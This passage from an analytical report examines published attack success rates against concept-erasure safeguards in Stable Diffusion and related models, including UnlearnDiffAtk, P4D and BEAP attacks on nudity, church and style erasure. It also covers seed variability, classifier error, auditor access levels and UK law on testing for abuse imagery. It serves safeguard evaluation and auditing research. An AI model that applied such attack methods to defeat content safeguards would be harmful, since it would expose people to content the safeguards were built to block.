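The table applies it to several of Zhang and colleagues' results, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Safeguard and content | Prompts | Failed, no attack | Failed, attack | Broken by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 142 | 29 | 108 | 79 of 113 (70%) |
| SLD-MAX, nudity | 142 | 47 | 117 | 70 of 95 (74%) |
| Forget-Me-Not, nudity | 142 | 125 | 139 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
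| ESD, churches | 50 | 7 | 30 | 23 of 43 (53%) |
| Forget-Me-Not, churches | 50 | 26 | 48 | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| ESD, Van Gogh's style | 50 | 1 | 16 | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| UCE, Van Gogh's style | 50 | 31 | 47 | 16 of 19 (84%) |

The attack's 97.89% success rate against Forget-Me-Not on nudity overstates its effect, because 125 of the 139 failures needed no attack. Excluding those leaves only 17 prompts, on which the attack succeeded 82% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 94%. The interval for ESD is 61% to 78%, so the two figures can't show which model resists the attack better. Ordinary prompts are enough to show the more useful finding, that Forget-Me-Not had erased very little.

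Results from random-text controls also need to be corrected for prompts that already failed without added text. The ESD model failed on 82 nudity prompts when random text was added, but 29 of those had failed without it. The random text therefore caused failures on 53 of the 113 prompts that had not previously failed (47%).

The formula assumes that a prompt that gets past the defence on its own also does so under attack. Zhang and colleagues' counting method guarantees this, but other studies score the attacked prompts separately, so an attack can do worse than no attack. In Beerens and colleagues' test, for example, UnlearnDiffAtk produced churches in 4.8% of images from an ESD model, against 20.2% for a plain request. The formula gives −19%, which is a sign that the attack's search failed rather than that the defence worked.

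### Why published rates are hard to compare

In the study that introduced BEAP, Komaei Koma and colleagues also ran UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD's nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure failed on 46% of prompts without an attack and on 61% with it. If every prompt that got past the erasure without an attack also did so with one, the attack succeeded on only 28% of the remaining prompts, compared with 70% in the original study. The two groups used different prompts and different classifiers, and they may have used different numbers of optimisation steps. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

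Prompt selection can change what a rate measures. Chin and colleagues dropped every prompt on which the safeguard had already failed, so their figures need no correction. But a similar rule applied to the nudity test above would have left about 17 prompts for Forget-Me-Not and 113 for ESD, so Forget-Me-Not, the weaker safeguard, would have been tested only on the few prompts it can handle.

The number of images per prompt matters just as much. If each image has an independent chance p of showing a church, the chance that at least one of k images shows it is

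1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 14% chance of succeeding with each image, its chance of succeeding at least once is 36% with three images, 45% with four and more than 99% with 40. Real rates rise more slowly, because some prompts succeed nearly every time and others almost never do. A larger attack budget also raises the success rate, since each extra step or query is another chance to succeed.

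Success rates can mislead when they are counted differently, as one of Zhang and colleagues' controls shows. They tried the original nudity prompts with new random seeds and report a success rate of 14.01% on ESD, lower than the 20.42% with the original seeds. But the 14.01% is the average share of tries that succeeded, whereas the 57.75% for random text apparently counts a prompt as a success if any of 40 tries worked. New seeds might have scored far higher if counted that way.

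Errors by the judge add to the uncertainty. Suppose a classifier recognises a share s of the images that really contain a church and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. The true rate is then

(observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If a classifier detects 90% of pictures that contain a church and wrongly flags 9% of those that don't, then a flagged rate of 30% means that about 26% of the pictures contain a church, and a flagged rate of 9% means that none do. Few studies measure the classifier's detection and false-positive rates, and the values for ordinary pictures may not apply to the strange ones that adversarial prompts produce.

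*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same erased models with two classifiers, NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, and with five human annotators. For each model, the classifiers scored 4,000 images and the annotators judged 2,000, generated from 100 prompts. EAP and ACE are two other erasure methods.

| Model (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
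| Unedited | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

The three judges rank the models in almost the same order but disagree about how often the models fail. For ESD, people found nudity more than four times as often as NudeNet did. In the *VisualErase* tests, NudeNet flagged armour and puppets as nudity. A detector can evidently err in either direction, depending on the images and its settings. One entry in the table may be wrong, because the human count for ACE (491 of 2,000) is the same as the OpenNSFW2 count (491 of 4,000).

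### Erased concepts that return without an attack

The main experiment in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* involves no attack. Komaei Koma and colleagues took 200 nudity prompts and generated one image for each with a fixed seed, as many benchmarks do. They then generated 20 more images per prompt from ordinary random noise. For the prompts that had passed the fixed-seed test, they measured how often other seeds produced nudity. They used OpenNSFW2 to detect it.

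| Model (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | One fixed seed | 20 random seeds | 20 seeds, only prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

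The first two columns of the table suggest that a fixed-seed benchmark doesn't make a model look much safer than it is, because one seed per prompt gives nearly the same overall failure rate as 20. It does mislead about individual prompts, since a prompt that passes once may fail with another seed. This is a narrower problem than the "safety illusion" that Komaei Koma and colleagues say fixed-seed testing creates. SalUn, the most reliable method in the table, also had the worst image quality.

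The last column matters for attack tests that start from prompts that have passed. At ESD's rate of 7% per image, up to 20% of such prompts would produce the content at least once in three new images, with no change to the wording (1 − 0.93³). P4D's two simple controls, shuffled words and random insertions, succeeded on 11% and 14% of nudity prompts against ESD. Some of those successes, and some of P4D's own, may therefore be due to chance rather than the altered text. Rerunning the original prompt with as many new seeds as the attack gets would measure the effect of chance.

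Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to the way erasure methods train. Most methods draw the starting noise at random, and once erasure is under way, much of that noise no longer leads to the unwanted content. Those training steps correct little. Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, generates images from 20 noise patterns, lets a detector score each one from 0 to 1, and trains on the four with the highest scores. Each pattern's weight in the loss is

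w_i = A_i / (mean of all A + γ)

where A_i is its score and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With only four patterns scoring 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the weights are about 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Nearly all the correction goes to the noise that still brings the concept back.

With this change, ESD's failures across the 20 seeds fell from 510 to 201 out of 4,000 images, and training took about seven and a half hours instead of four and a half. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD fell from 76.35% to 23.28%, even though training used no adversarial prompts. The attack may have relied partly on weak spots that ordinary noise also exposes.

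The attack results for the other methods are harder to interpret. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 2.81% of the time against the standard ACE model, even though that model had failed on 14% of prompts without an attack. Either the attack test used different prompts or counted successes differently, or the attack worked very badly.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested seeds on newer models. An erased copy of Stable Diffusion 3 produced nudity in 31% of images and an erased copy of FLUX.1 [dev] in 25%, compared with 39% for the unedited FLUX.1 [dev]. They report no attacks on either model. Both models date from 2024, but FLUX.1 [dev] is still among the newest in the white-box tests described so far, most of which used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. Outsiders can't run a white-box test on a closed image generator without its developer's cooperation, so this research provides little direct evidence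 about many of the services people use in late 2026.

### Why study prompts if the attacker has the weights?

Someone with a model's weights has easier options than spending half an hour searching for three odd tokens. They can delete the safety checker, fine-tune the model until the concept returns or, if the model is a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the concept erased, download the original. In the BEAP study, Komaei Koma and colleagues criticise earlier attacks as unrealistic because they either need the weights or produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch.

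The objection is largely right about how people misuse open models. Filters and weight edits offer little protection against a determined person with a copy of the model, and a more robust erasure method would not change that.

Testers can also use white-box attacks to check claims that a concept has been removed from a model. If a developer says that a model can no longer generate churches, a single prompt that makes it generate one refutes the claim, even if no user would ever type that prompt. Attacks that use fine-tuning, learned vectors or recovered noise are weaker tests, because the attacker's pictures may supply the concept. A successful prompt attack doesn't show that ordinary users are likely to see the concept. To find that out, the tester needs ordinary prompts and many random seeds.

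Attacks on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed services, where users cannot switch off the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues reused prompts optimised on an ESD copy of version 1.4. The prompts produced nudity 90% of the time on the unedited version 1.4, 42% on version 2.0 and about 55% on version 2.1. Version 2.0 was trained on filtered data, so the 42% is some evidence that the prompts carry over to a differently trained model. But the comparison gives no rate for the original, unoptimised prompts on version 2.0, so the attack's own contribution is unknown. P4D's prompts also sometimes worked on Midjourney and DALL·E 3. These results support claims only about the services and versions tested.

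The third use is testing before release, when developers can compare two versions of a safeguard with the same prompts and budget, switch a guidance safeguard off during the search to check for information obfuscation, and train the next version on the failures they find. These tests support claims that one version is harder to break than another by a given method, but they don't predict how often real users will get past the safeguard, since real users search differently.

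Surviving a white-box attack does not guarantee that a model is safe against attackers with less access. The guarantee would hold only if the attack found nearly every weakness, and BEAP's lead over UnlearnDiffAtk shows that current attacks do not.

### How much access outside auditors need

If white-box tests are most useful to people who have the weights, outside auditors are at a disadvantage. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should get more than the ability to send queries. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe grey-box access, which reveals some internal values, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

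| Access | What an auditor could test on an image generator |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Ordinary prompts with many seeds; BEAP |
| Grey-box | Ring-A-Bell, using encodings from the service's own text encoder |
| White-box | UnlearnDiffAtk; Concept Inversion; fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Whether the training data contained the content; which prompts the developer has already tried |

Casper and colleagues argue that gradients make some searches far more efficient, and that many black-box attacks depend on white-box access because the attacker optimises an input on an open model and then transfers it. An auditor limited to queries also can't study the parts of a system separately, and so may not learn why it refused a request. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but not that none does. Casper and colleagues think that studying a model's internal workings could provide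 better evidence that failures are absent, though they acknowledge that the methods are immature.

The attacks also suggest that auditors can judge a fix better if they have the model weights from both before and after it. P4D needs both sets, so an auditor who receives only the erased version can't run it, though they can still run UnlearnDiffAtk.

Most of Casper and colleagues' evidence about attacks comes from image classifiers and language models. Gradients give a less consistent advantage against erased image generators, since random text accounted for two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain on nudity, and BEAP, which uses no gradients, did better. Casper and colleagues describe some black-box attacks on language models as competitive, and they recommend white-box methods as a complement because the two kinds of attack find different failures. Their argument about separate components is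 stronger for image generators, because a safety checker can hide the fact that the model still generates everything that was supposed to be erased.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Repeated queries give concrete evidence about the system people actually use, with fewer of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access. The two positions are compatible because an audit can use queries to learn how a service behaves and white-box tests to find out why.

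Auditors seldom get more than the minimum, black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations. They also have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At UnlearnDiffAtk's speed of 26 minutes per prompt, testing an image generator on the 142 nudity prompts would take about two and a half days on one graphics card. All 1,625 of Zhang and colleagues' nudity, violence and illegal-activity prompts would take about a month, so an auditor with a week would need several cards or a smaller sample.

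Developers have reasons to refuse auditors deep access. Charnock and colleagues list the theft of weights, the loss of trade secrets and the risk that evaluators who work for several companies carry knowledge from one to another. Even partial access can leak information, since a language model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. An auditor with deep access also learns which methods get past the safeguards, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Supervising an audit takes staff time and may delay a release. If an image model's weights leaked, the damage would be especially hard to repair, because anyone who obtained them could remove every safeguard.

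Self-interest is also one reason companies resist giving evaluators more access. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

Many white-box tests don't require handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors send their tests to the developer's servers and receive only the results. An auditor could run UnlearnDiffAtk this way and get back the prompts, the images and the record of the loss. The interface would need careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work at a secure site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules,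 like those for financial auditors, could discourage leaks.

Charnock and colleagues expect such measures to solve most of the problem, but their evidence comes mainly from practice in other industries. Some of the technical tools are still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, let an outsider run computations on data without seeing it, but they require all parties to be online at once.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining the term. It says only that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases, in order, to three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. On their reading, a company could follow the Code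 while offering only query access, at least for minor updates or low-risk models. They developed this interpretation for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, not for safeguards in image generators.

### Tests that the law restricts

For some content, the law is a bigger obstacle to testing than lack of access. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal, including AI-generated ones. A developer therefore can't test a safeguard against this material by trying to defeat it and inspecting the images, as researchers do with safeguards against images of churches. According to a memorandum to the UK Parliament, developers as a result can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

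In November 2025 UK ministers announced a way around this. They would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that these testers could examine a model before its release, and that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The government also planned an expert group to oversee the work. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) says the group would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers, who might find the work distressing.

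The Act now lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised persons a defence to the relevant offences. This is not a general permission, so an organisation that wants to make a model safer can rely on the defence only if the regulations cover it.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence that could affect white-box research. It will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. That wording plainly covers a model fine-tuned for the purpose, and it may also cover a prompt or learned vector optimised for it.

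The offence has its own defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the security services and for the communications regulator Ofcom. The defendant has to prove that one applies, and none is a general exemption for research. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. In late August 2026 the published text of the Act still marked the offence as not in force, but the existing ban on making the images applies regardless.

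A test that is permitted in one country may be illegal in another. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses how US and UK law differ on AI-made images. Even an auditor with full white-box access under the EU's Code of Practice would still have to obey the criminal law on what the model may generate.

Testers without authorisation can still lawfully collect some evidence. They can test whether a prompt filter rejects a written request without sending that request to an image model. They can also measure how well the same erasure method works on a harmless concept. Those results may not carry over to other concepts, because UnlearnDiffAtk's success against ESD models varied by concept. Among prompts on which the erasure had held, it broke 53% for churches and 31% for Van Gogh's style.

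Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, also helps here. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked child abuse material in widely used training datasets. Finding it did not require generating any images. However, training data gives only indirect evidence of whether a model's safeguards would hold.
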